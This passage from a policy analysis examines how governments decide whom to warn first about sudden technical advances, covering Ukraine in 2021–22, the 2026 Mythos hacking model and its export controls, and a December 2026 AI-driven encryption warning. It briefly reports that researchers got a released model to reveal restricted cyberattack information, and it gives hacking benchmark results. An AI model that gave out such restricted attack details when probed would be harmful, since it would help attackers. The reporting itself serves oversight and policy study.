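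Diplomacy continued alongside the disclosures. Biden held a two-hour video call with Putin on December 7, partly to show France and Germany that he was looking for a peaceful way out. On December 17 Russia presented two draft treaties, one to the United States and one to NATO. They would have barred NATO from admitting new members or deploying forces in Eastern Europe.

Three rounds of talks followed in one week of January 2022:

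| Date | Place | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | Geneva | The United States and Russia |
| January 12 | Brussels | Russia and all 30 allies, in the NATO–Russia Council |
| January 13 | Vienna | The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Ukraine |

Ukraine attended only the last of these meetings. The United States coordinated its position with its allies and Ukraine throughout, because Russia's proposal of two separate treaties was an obvious way to divide them. American officials offered to negotiate over missile deployments and military exercises, and to revive a lapsed treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but they refused to let Russia veto NATO membership. The United States and NATO replied in writing on January 26. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, saw a "kernel of rationality" in the American reply, but Russia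 said its central demands remained unmet.

Responsible Statecraft (2022) argues that the Biden administration used its early warning well to prepare allies but made a poor effort to avert the war. It quotes Lavrov calling a guarantee against NATO's eastward expansion "the key to everything". Gurantz, by contrast, argues that the Russian drafts were so extreme that they looked designed for rejection, though he leaves open whether an acceptable agreement could have prevented the invasion. The United States offered real concessions, but not the one Russia said it wanted most, so the failure of the talks does not prove that Putin could not have been persuaded.

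### Whether confronting Putin early helped

Burns went to Moscow within days of the first allied briefings, about two weeks before Haines briefed NATO and well before the allies had even agreed to plan. The short gap made it unlikely that Putin would hear from someone else first. At the invented leak rate used earlier, four governments holding a secret for three days (12 government-days) have a 6% chance of a leak. If Burns had waited until NATO's other 29 members had known for a month, the chance would have been about 99%.

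The real secret came out even sooner. *The New York Times* reported the American warnings to allies on November 19, two days after Haines spoke in Brussels. Officials may have wanted the story to appear. If Burns had not already gone to Moscow, Putin would have learned from a newspaper that Washington was rallying NATO against him.

Warning Russia early weakened the threat, however, because Burns could not promise that Europe would help impose the severe consequences he threatened. Jones reports that Putin expected domestic politics to distract France and Germany, and Europe's need for Russian gas to limit sanctions. Those expectations were plausible at the time. On January 19, eleven weeks after Burns's trip, Biden publicly admitted that NATO members might disagree about how to respond to a "minor incursion".

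The unusual detail Burns gave could also have helped Russian counterintelligence look for the sources. Jones warns that an adversary learns from every disclosure where the United States is collecting information. But American agencies were still producing new, specific reports in January and February, so they evidently had not lost all their sources.

The early trip probably did more good than harm. It gave Putin a chance to back down before either side had committed itself publicly, and Washington could repeat the threat once its allies were ready to support it. It also revealed little, because Putin, like Khrushchev in 1962, already knew his own plan. Telling a rival this early about AI acceleration in American companies would reveal more.

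### Sanctions, invasion and accusations

The allies prepared sanctions much faster than they had in 2014, when Russian soldiers in unmarked uniforms took Crimea before anybody had agreed on a response. During the winter of 2021–22, American officials worked with allies on penalties for Russian banks, technology imports and Putin's inner circle, and arranged alternative fuel supplies for Europe. On February 26, two days after the invasion, the United States, Britain, Canada and the European Union agreed to cut selected Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main international network for payment messages, and to restrict the Russian central bank's use of its reserves. Much of their willingness to do this came from the shock of the invasion, but the months of planning let them act within days.

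The warnings did not deter Putin, who had massed as many as 190,000 troops by February. On December 8, Biden had publicly ruled out sending American forces to Ukraine, so Putin faced sanctions and a better-armed Ukraine but not a war with the United States. He had built up financial reserves to withstand sanctions, and he seems to have expected a quick victory. Briefing NATO before Moscow, or Moscow before Rome, probably would not have changed that calculation, so the failure to deter him is little evidence about the order of the briefings.

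Russian officials described the allied response as hostile. They denied any plan to invade, accused NATO and Ukraine of raising tensions, and claimed that Washington and Kyiv were plotting to justify an attack on separatist territory. They also protested American bomber and surveillance flights and naval exercises with Ukraine. Some allies at Haines's briefing had feared that a strong NATO reaction might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Zelensky had a similar worry about the American predictions.

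But the allied talks cannot have caused the plan, because the plan came first. In July, Putin had published his essay denying that Ukrainians were a separate people, and the buildup began in September. The Americans also kept their military response small, with only 3,000 extra troops for Eastern Europe before the invasion, and Moscow still complained. Russian officials needed an excuse for war and would probably have complained about any allied meeting, so their accusations are poor evidence of how an undecided rival would interpret one. NATO's eastern members formally requested Article 4 talks only on the day of the invasion.

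### Obstacles to sharing and Byman's remedies

The United States shared a great deal in 2021 because the president wanted it shared. Byman's study, which draws on more than 35 off-the-record interviews with American and allied officials and experts, explains why such sharing is not routine. Its main examples are Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland and South Korea, so it is more informative about the American system than about French or German doubts. Byman asked mostly about problems, but the vast majority of his interviewees valued what the United States shared with them.

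| Obstacle | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistrust | Some South Korean analysts suspect that Washington shares only intelligence that supports its policies | Build trust on low-risk subjects, such as climate |
| Fear of dependence | One 2017 report found that the United States supplied 90% of the Five Eyes intelligence Australia received | Encourage allies to invest in their own services |
| Weak security | Russian spies have repeatedly penetrated Polish agencies | Help allies improve, and accept some risk meanwhile |
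| Incompatible systems | Japan has few terminals for exchanging secrets | Buy systems that work together |
| Bureaucracy | American officials mark documents as closed to foreigners by default | Train and reward officials who share well |

The bureaucratic obstacle is that American analysts risk punishment for sharing too much but almost nothing for sharing too little. Even an order from the top may not help. One foreign officer told Byman that "A Four Star can say 'release everything'" and a junior official elsewhere can still block the document over a missing label. American guidance calls for an answer to a sharing request within seven working days, but an American official said the process can take a day or a month. If AI research sped up as much as Chan and colleagues consider possible, a month's delay could make a briefing obsolete.

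Byman proposes releasing some documents automatically if nobody decides by a deadline. That would help less with the best evidence of AI acceleration, because he exempts documents with significant extra restrictions. The evidence would also come from American companies and could involve their trade secrets, a problem that satellite photographs of Russian tanks did not raise. Byman notes that the FBI already finds it hard, for legal and political reasons, to share information abroad when it concerns American citizens. Washington might face similar difficulties with trade secrets, and it would be better to settle them in advance.

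Byman also suggests forming small groups that share intelligence on a single subject, such as China, instead of enlarging the Five Eyes. The China group would include Japan and South Korea. A similar group for AI could include the countries that matter most to the chip supply, though Byman concedes that any new club creates "haves and have-nots" and may cause resentment. Members of an AI group could at least learn one another's systems before a crisis. One official told Byman that without such preparation, the key people may still be exchanging business cards when they ought to be working.

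## The Mythos release and the Five Eyes warning of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. American officials heard about it privately beforehand, Britain tested it early, and most other governments probably read about it in the news. In June the United States barred all foreigners from the newest version for 18 days, during which the Five Eyes issued a joint public warning about AI and hacking. These events concerned hacking rather than the speed of AI research, but they put governments in a similar position, with one country holding a dangerous capability that its allies and rivals wanted to understand.

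### Who heard about Mythos, and when

Before anyone outside the company could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic briefed senior American officials on how the model could help both attackers and defenders. Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) reports that the company spoke to CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, and to the institute at NIST that tests AI. On April 7 Anthropic announced the model but did not release it to the public. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organizations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software.

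Britain's AI Security Institute got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, though it is unclear whether this came before April 7. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the testers could not tell whether the model would beat a well-protected one.

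British officials therefore did not have to rely on Anthropic or Washington to tell them how dangerous the model was. Britain had been in the same position in 2021, when its agencies saw much of the evidence behind the American warning about Ukraine. By publishing its results, the institute also gave other governments better evidence than a company's claims about its own product.

The European Union pressed for access to Mythos from April onward. In May OpenAI offered the European Commission a rival model that could find software flaws (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Commission officials traveled to San Francisco on May 28 to ask Anthropic for Mythos. A few days later Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would get it. But the two sides still had to agree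 on secure arrangements, and on July 1 a Commission spokesman was still looking forward to "intensifying" the discussions.

A representative of a Chinese think tank also pressed Anthropic's staff for access to the model at a closed meeting in Singapore, apparently in April, and they refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, which summarizes a New York Times report, adds that the request alarmed the White House National Security Council and that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it. China could have used the model to repair its own software as well as to attack that of others.

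| Government or body | How it first learned | Use of the model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Private briefings before release | Agencies tested it for defense and espionage |
| Britain | Early access or the announcement | Its AI institute ran tests in the spring |
| Canada | Probably the announcement | From June, through its cybersecurity center |
| European Union | Probably the announcement | Offered to ENISA in June, with terms unsettled |
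| China | Probably the announcement | Refused |

Governments complained mostly about access. Everyone knew from the April announcement that the model existed, but governments without access could not check the claims about it or use it to look for flaws in their own systems.

### Anthropic's decisions and Washington's

Anthropic chose whom to brief and which organizations to admit, but the American government increasingly influenced those choices.

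| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Limit Mythos Preview to about 50 partners | Anthropic |
| Late April | Oppose adding about 70 companies | White House |
| June 2 | Add about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries | Anthropic, after talks with the US government |
| June 12 | Bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department |
| June 12 | Shut off both models for everybody | Anthropic, to comply |
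| Late June | Let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos | US government |
| June 30 | Withdraw the controls | Commerce Department |

The White House objected in April to Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos, citing security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Five weeks later Anthropic announced an expansion twice as large as the one it had planned. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of work with the US government beforehand, so officials had presumably dropped their objection or Anthropic had met it. The new partners came from all four of America's Five Eyes allies and from France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and several other countries, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new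 partners*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

Some allies had to seek access through Washington. Anthropic reportedly told EU officials that it would need to consult the administration before sharing the model with foreign governments. Japan obtained a promise of access when Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, visited Tokyo in May, according to Japan Today. Allies waiting for access could not easily tell whether the company or the government was delaying it.

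A government planning to warn others about AI acceleration would face the same confusion. A company might brief a foreign testing institute before its own government had decided which countries to tell first. Officials would need to agree with the companies in advance on who briefs whom.

### AI at the Beijing summit in May

President Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May, five weeks after the Mythos announcement. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a Los Angeles Times report, said that American and Chinese officials had quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel for AI. Officials told the newspaper that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted the discussions. The week before the visit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) noted in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the two governments had not resumed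 their formal dialogue on AI risk since the Geneva meeting of 2024.

The summit produced little on AI that outsiders could verify. Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations news brief *Trump Wraps China Visit* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". They signed nothing on AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry among the results and does not mention AI.

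There is no public record of Washington privately warning Beijing about Mythos, either before April 7 or at the summit. The known talks took place after both governments had read about the model. They also concerned the easiest part of the problem, since criminals with a powerful hacking tool threaten both countries. AI acceleration would be harder to discuss. In Geneva, Chinese officials had treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls.

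Jake Sullivan, who had tried to build the channel under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese sense of urgency had since increased. A demonstrated capability probably did more to raise it than another American briefing on hypothetical risks would have.

### The order of June 12

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, which remained restricted, but had more safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got the model to reveal restricted information about cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026).

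At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company could not reliably separate its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. It argued that the technique it had reviewed exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

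An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, handled the order. The government did not publish the text, so most of what is known about its scope comes from Anthropic. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, indirectly confirmed part of that account when he withdrew the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him ending the license requirement for both exports and "deemed" exports, which are releases of technology to foreigners inside the United States.

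The order is therefore no longer in force, though the Commerce Department can restrict access again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release. As a result, the American government will probably keep learning about new capabilities before its allies do.

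### Allied discontent in Europe and at NATO

The letter reached Anthropic at 11:21 on a Friday night, Brussels time, and European governments seem to have had no notice. As far as is known, the order treated British and Chinese officials the same way. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman for technology sovereignty, accepted that serious AI risks could justify restrictions but objected to including trusted partners. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe." Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, called the order a "kill switch" because it showed that Washington could turn off technology Europeans relied on.

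The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met in France the following week. Several delegations discussed with Lutnick a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argued at a lunch with the leaders and AI executives that sharing was in both sides' interest. Outside Europe, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted more than earlier notice and asked for partners to help set controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

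Excluding allies did real but limited harm. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, while the order was still in force. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* found that trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists held up because of years of joint work. More than 100 American and allied experts publicly asked Washington to lift the restrictions. The lasting harm is harder to measure. European officials already wanted to depend less on American technology, and the order gave them a much stronger case for funding alternatives.

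Reports of allied discontent continued before NATO's summit in Ankara on July 7 and 8. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, which draws on Politico, describes frustrated European allies. US Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure them that the United States would not "alienate them" over access. But the Estonian cyber ambassador it quotes was urging NATO to adapt to AI, not criticizing Washington. EU officials' complaints in June are stronger evidence of allied anger because the officials made them openly.

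At the Ankara summit, the allies kept any quarrel private. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of NATO cyber policy, had predicted this because allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) contains only a short phrase about "adopting powerful AI models". According to *NATO After Ankara* (2026), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, the European allies' main unspoken aims included avoiding a public argument with the United States. The controls had also ended a week earlier, which left less to argue about. The calm summit is therefore poor evidence that allies were content, and a government that relied on NATO communiqués to judge the harm from excluding allies would probably underestimate it.

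### The Five Eyes statement of June 22

On June 22, with the access order still in force, six officials from the Five Eyes countries published a joint warning. Four were the heads of the national cybersecurity centers of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and the two Americans were the acting director of CISA and the head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA). *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) predicted that the most advanced models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense, and warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

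They addressed company boards and executives, not foreign governments. They asked businesses to disconnect systems that did not need to be exposed, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported software, control who could log in, and rehearse for breaches. They also urged companies to use AI in their own defenses. They acknowledged that the practical steps were familiar, though now more urgent.

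The four allied agencies must have agreed to the text before it appeared. In effect, the United States consulted its close allies first, then notified wider coalition members such as Germany and rivals such as China at the same time by publishing the text on public websites. This was easy because the text revealed so little. The signatories named no country or company, and CyberScoop points out that they did not specifically cite secret sources. A public warning about AI acceleration would probably have to be just as vague.

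The sentence about months could also be read in different ways. CyberScoop took it to mean that advanced hacking abilities would be widely available within a year. According to a Chinese news site's summary, the *Financial Times* took it to mean that the West's lead in AI might last only months. The statement never mentions a Western lead. But officials soon told American journalists something similar, saying that the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Neutral wording does little to reassure a rival if officials then tell reporters that the rival is part of the reason for the urgency.

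### How China responded

By 10:54 a.m. on June 23 in Shanghai, still the evening of June 22 in Washington, the nationalist news site Guancha (观察者网) had published an article on the statement, *五眼联盟警告：西方AI优势或在数月内被赶超* (2026). Its headline says that the West's AI advantage could disappear within months. The article acknowledges that the statement named neither China nor Russia, but accuses the Five Eyes of acting like a thief shouting "stop thief". It cites a *Financial Times* report that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to find weaknesses in China's power grid. It also repeats Chinese allegations that the United States had launched cyberattacks on China through Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands.

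An article on a news site is weaker evidence of Beijing's thinking than a statement by its foreign ministry. The ministry's closest recorded reactions are to two other warnings. In one, earlier in June, the Five Eyes accused Chinese military intelligence of posing as recruiters on sites such as LinkedIn. *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (Berger, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that the group's members themselves spied extensively.

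In November Mao responded to a British assessment that did name China. The National Cyber Security Centre had judged it "highly likely" that China would frequently use AI for hacking by 2028. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) reports that Mao accused Britain of politicizing cybersecurity and using old complaints about cyberattacks to hold back Chinese AI. She said this would damage Britain's credibility in AI safety cooperation, and called for new international rules under the United Nations.

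These responses look like routine rejection, and they were milder than the reaction to AUKUS in 2021. Mao disputed the accusation, criticized the accuser and proposed a forum in which China has more influence. She announced no countermeasure, and her complaint in November was about Britain alone. Guancha came closer to describing a hostile bloc when it listed countries that the Americans had supposedly used for attacks, but it presented them as America's tools.

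Chinese leaders may have been more worried in private. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some thought they might never catch up. If American officials are right that Beijing approved the request in Singapore, the Chinese government wanted the model enough to ask an American company for it, which suggests it worried more about lacking Mythos than about what the allies might be planning together.

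## The encryption warning of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, American officials announced that AI companies had privately told them about discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. Britain heard about the discoveries through classified channels, while officials elsewhere in Europe complained that they had little reliable information. Although the warning concerned the mathematics of code-breaking rather than AI acceleration, it is the closest real case, because companies told one government about a sudden advance and that government then had to decide which others to tell.

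### What the companies found

Most online security depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. *La Maison-Blanche se prépare à une crise systémique du chiffrement* (Bloj, 2026) gives the standard example. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but an ordinary computer cannot recover the primes from the product. RSA, one of the two main methods of securing websites, relies on this. The other, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different problem of the same kind. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve both problems. No such machine exists yet, but NIST has already published replacement standards, called post-quantum cryptography, which use other mathematics and run on ordinary computers.

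Anthropic had published some of its code-breaking results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes new attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened systems in use. The company shared the work with the US government and industry partners before publishing it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. On November 30, Anthropic published further results on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards.

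The December warning was about different findings, which nobody has published. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards. They also hadn't said whether the discoveries break those standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

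### From private talks to a public warning

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the government since the summer. They told the NSA and the AI institute at NIST that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work.

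| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Summer onward | Companies privately report their progress to American agencies |
| October | Anthropic pauses AI-powered cryptography research |
| November | Google does the same |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes its separate work on lattices |
| December 2 | American agencies warn the public, and eight technology companies endorse their advice |
| December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre briefs journalists |
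| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |

VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. A Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites anonymous sources who said that all three had paused at the NSA's request. The dates for Anthropic and Google come from that report. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions.

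On December 2, the American NSA, CISA and White House cyber office said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a second part of the warning, the NSA alone urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The two messages are compatible, because replacing encryption takes years and a distant threat can justify starting now. But a reader who saw only one of them could be reassured or alarmed, depending on which it was.

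The NSA also published technical guidance. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in it the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies widely use. The agency did not say there that anyone had broken them. VandeHei adds that the NSA went public sooner than even the companies expected, which may be one reason the announcement was so confusing.

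### Which governments knew

The people and organizations involved fall into three circles, according to how much they could see.

| Circle | Who was in it | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | Anthropic, OpenAI and American agencies | The discoveries themselves |
| Middle | Britain's cyber agency, Cloudflare and probably some outside cryptographers | Confidential briefings |
| Outer | The public and many European officials | Statements that named no broken algorithm |

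The American company Cloudflare handles a large share of the world's web traffic. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote online that it had received a briefing and that the matter was serious. The eight companies that endorsed the NSA's advice on December 2 did so within hours, so they probably knew it was coming. Some American companies therefore seem to have known more than several treaty allies did.

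Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to journalists on December 3 that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) also reports that he added to the American account, saying that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms currently in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published work on lattices. The American statement had left unclear whether the discovery was connected to that work.

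Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. He said questions about who made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". Britain seems to have had early information but no control over its release, and nothing in his remarks suggests that Washington asked for British views on the announcement. He also did not say when Britain learned of the discovery, so its head start could have been months or a single day.

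It is less clear what the rest of the Five Eyes knew. All five countries had signed a warning about AI and hacking in June, as CyberScoop reported, but only American agencies signed the December statement. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published its own notice, *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026), on December 5. Its title refers to "future cryptographic threats", which is no more specific than the American text. On November 4, Australia's cyber agency had joined the NSA and CISA in publishing questions for organizations to ask their suppliers about post-quantum encryption, according to the NSA (2026). Anthropic had reportedly stopped its research by then, so the timing suggests Australia may have known something. But governments had been promoting post-quantum encryption for years, and the Australian advice may have been routine.

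Outside the Five Eyes, officials mostly repeated the American position. On December 3 Germany's cyber agency also insisted there was no immediate threat. It could have reached that view from a private briefing or from the American statement alone. Thomas Regnier, the European Commission spokesman, told reporters the same day that Europe shared the American concerns and assessment. Times of Suriname's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* quotes him on quantum computers and the EU's plan to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030. Unlike Whitehouse, he added nothing about the discoveries.

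*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Martin and Constantin, 2026) describes a briefing for Britain but mentions none for France or Japan. Either country may still have been briefed, since governments often keep such briefings secret.

### The complaint from Europe

European officials were less content than Regnier's public agreement suggested. Politico reported that they had been trying to assess the risks and calm the public without enough reliable information, according to Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a Russian-language summary. European governments were exchanging information, and the Commission was consulting internally. Politico compared the situation to the spring, when Europeans had to interpret partial information about Mythos from across the Atlantic.

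Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer at KU Leuven, asked Politico how much information had been made available and whether outsiders would ever see the algorithms. He expected Europeans to receive the most important information late, which he thought was very bad.

This is decent evidence of irritation but weak evidence of lasting damage. Preneel is an academic who speaks for no government, and the summary reports the officials' complaints secondhand. Many American experts were equally uninformed, so some of the anger was about secrecy in general rather than the treatment of allies. No European government lost a contract because of the warning, as France did in 2021, or had its policy overturned, as Japan did in 1971.

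The comparison with Britain is harder for Washington to explain away. Germany and France have their own code-breakers and many systems to protect, and they could read in the press that London had received a classified briefing. On December 3, the Commission had to answer questions about the discovery, and the same day a British official was explaining its basic nature to journalists.

### China and the public notice

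China could read the American warning on December 2 at the same time as most of Washington's allies. Neither VandeHei's account of the private talks nor Matishak and Martin's report on the announcement mentions earlier notice to Beijing. Such notice would have been surprising, because VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. In September the NSA (2026) and two other agencies had accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs.

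CGTN, Chinese state television's international service, covered the warning in *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). The article opens in almost the same words as an agency story published the day before, EUalive's *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026), so CGTN probably used agency copy. The article is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders thought. Still, its headline does not accuse anyone, unlike the Guancha article about the Five Eyes warning in June.

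The American notice may have been easier for a rival to accept because it advised everyone to adopt stronger encryption, which China could do too. If Chinese agencies follow that advice, the NSA will find it harder to read their messages, so the United States gave up something by speaking publicly.

However, the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and it had just announced that it knew of a weakness it would not describe. An official in Beijing could suspect that the Americans and British were already using it. A warning about AI acceleration could arouse the same suspicion.

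### The case for saying little

The best argument for the American approach is that most governments could act on the warning without knowing what the companies had found. The remedy was the same whichever algorithm was weak, and NIST had already published the new standards. Governments had good reason to hurry in any case, because the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, so every month of delay exposes more secrets.

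Secrecy also protected the method, since a finished attack could do great harm in the wrong hands. VandeHei notes that the companies holding this one are responsible for their own security. The companies endorsed the caution, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies consulted the government on "what to disclose and when".

Britain's behavior supports the claim that there was no emergency, and it is better evidence than an American assurance because Britain had seen more of the underlying information in a classified briefing. After the briefing, its cyber agency kept its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Whitehouse told organizations that the deadlines "aren't optional" but did not bring them forward. He also did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

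Anthropic and OpenAI, who know the most, are moving faster and plan to finish converting their own systems in the first half of 2027. Two companies can change their systems more easily than a government can, so their earlier date doesn't prove that Britain is wrong. But an ally that hadn't been briefed would see only that the companies that made the discovery were moving about three years ahead of its own deadline, and might well conclude that the danger was closer than officials admitted.

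Segal (2026), in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, views the whole process favorably, calling the coordination between the companies and the government a positive sign that he hopes to see repeated. He blames much of the alarm on people who read more into the warnings than they contained, such as Elon Musk, who declared that older protocols were no longer secure.

These arguments justify months of secrecy better than they justify giving most allies no notice of the announcement. At the invented leak rate used earlier, the news would almost certainly have leaked before December 2 if Washington had told all 31 NATO allies at the start of October. Sending them the text one day ahead would have carried a 14% chance of a leak, and a leak would only have revealed what the public was about to read. European officials would have had a day to prepare their answers and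 question the NSA.

### The cost of a vague notice

For several days after the warning, people online speculated that RSA or elliptic-curve encryption had been broken and that banks would become vulnerable within days or weeks. Johnson attributes this to an "information vacuum". Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that by December 3 experts were telling businesses that they had no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption, but were still urging them to upgrade quickly. Two days later an American official told Axios that nobody had to hoard food.

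In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) makes the fullest case against how the warning was handled. He argues that the experts who could explain the discoveries have promised to stay silent and risk losing access to information if they speak. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted only a short statement late on December 3 that named no algorithms and did not seem to address the secret findings. Soghoian worries that frightened organizations will rush their upgrades, which costs more and can knock important systems offline. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to make NIST its public voice instead of the NSA.

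The secrecy about which algorithms were weak may not have achieved much either. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied the methods that the NSA told operators to remove. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers use that word even for attacks that are far from practical, and neither report confirms that an attack exists. But if one engineer could infer this much from a public document, Chinese intelligence could too, while a transport ministry in a smaller allied country probably could not.

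As Segal says, the American statement explicitly denied an immediate threat, but Soghoian is right that the denial gave too little detail to settle the matter. Officials could have confirmed which algorithms were affected, and whether the attack broke or merely weakened them, while keeping the method secret. Naming an algorithm would have given attackers a better idea of where to look, but it would also have let partners decide which systems to replace first. The same compromise would be harder with AI acceleration because there is no ready replacement to adopt. A government that received a vague warning would have to work out what to do as well as how quickly to do it.

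### The NSA's proposed first look

Governments may soon learn about such discoveries in a more fixed order. Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA was considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant finding from AI-powered code-breaking research. People doing sensitive work in this field would need American security clearances. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

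With a fixed first recipient, companies would know whom to call and allies would know which agency to ask. But allied governments would also depend on an agency with a strong interest in keeping useful weaknesses to itself. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew about these weaknesses before the companies found them, which only people with access to classified information can answer.

By December 8, Politico had reported that European experts feared depending on American intelligence for this knowledge, according to a Ukrainian summary, УНН's *Європу непокоїть можливий контроль США над шифруванням через ШІ* (2026). The clearance rule would make that dependence worse. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, so the rule could keep allied cryptographers out of the research and leave their governments relying on whatever summary the NSA chose to send.

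## What AI governance proposals say about who is told first
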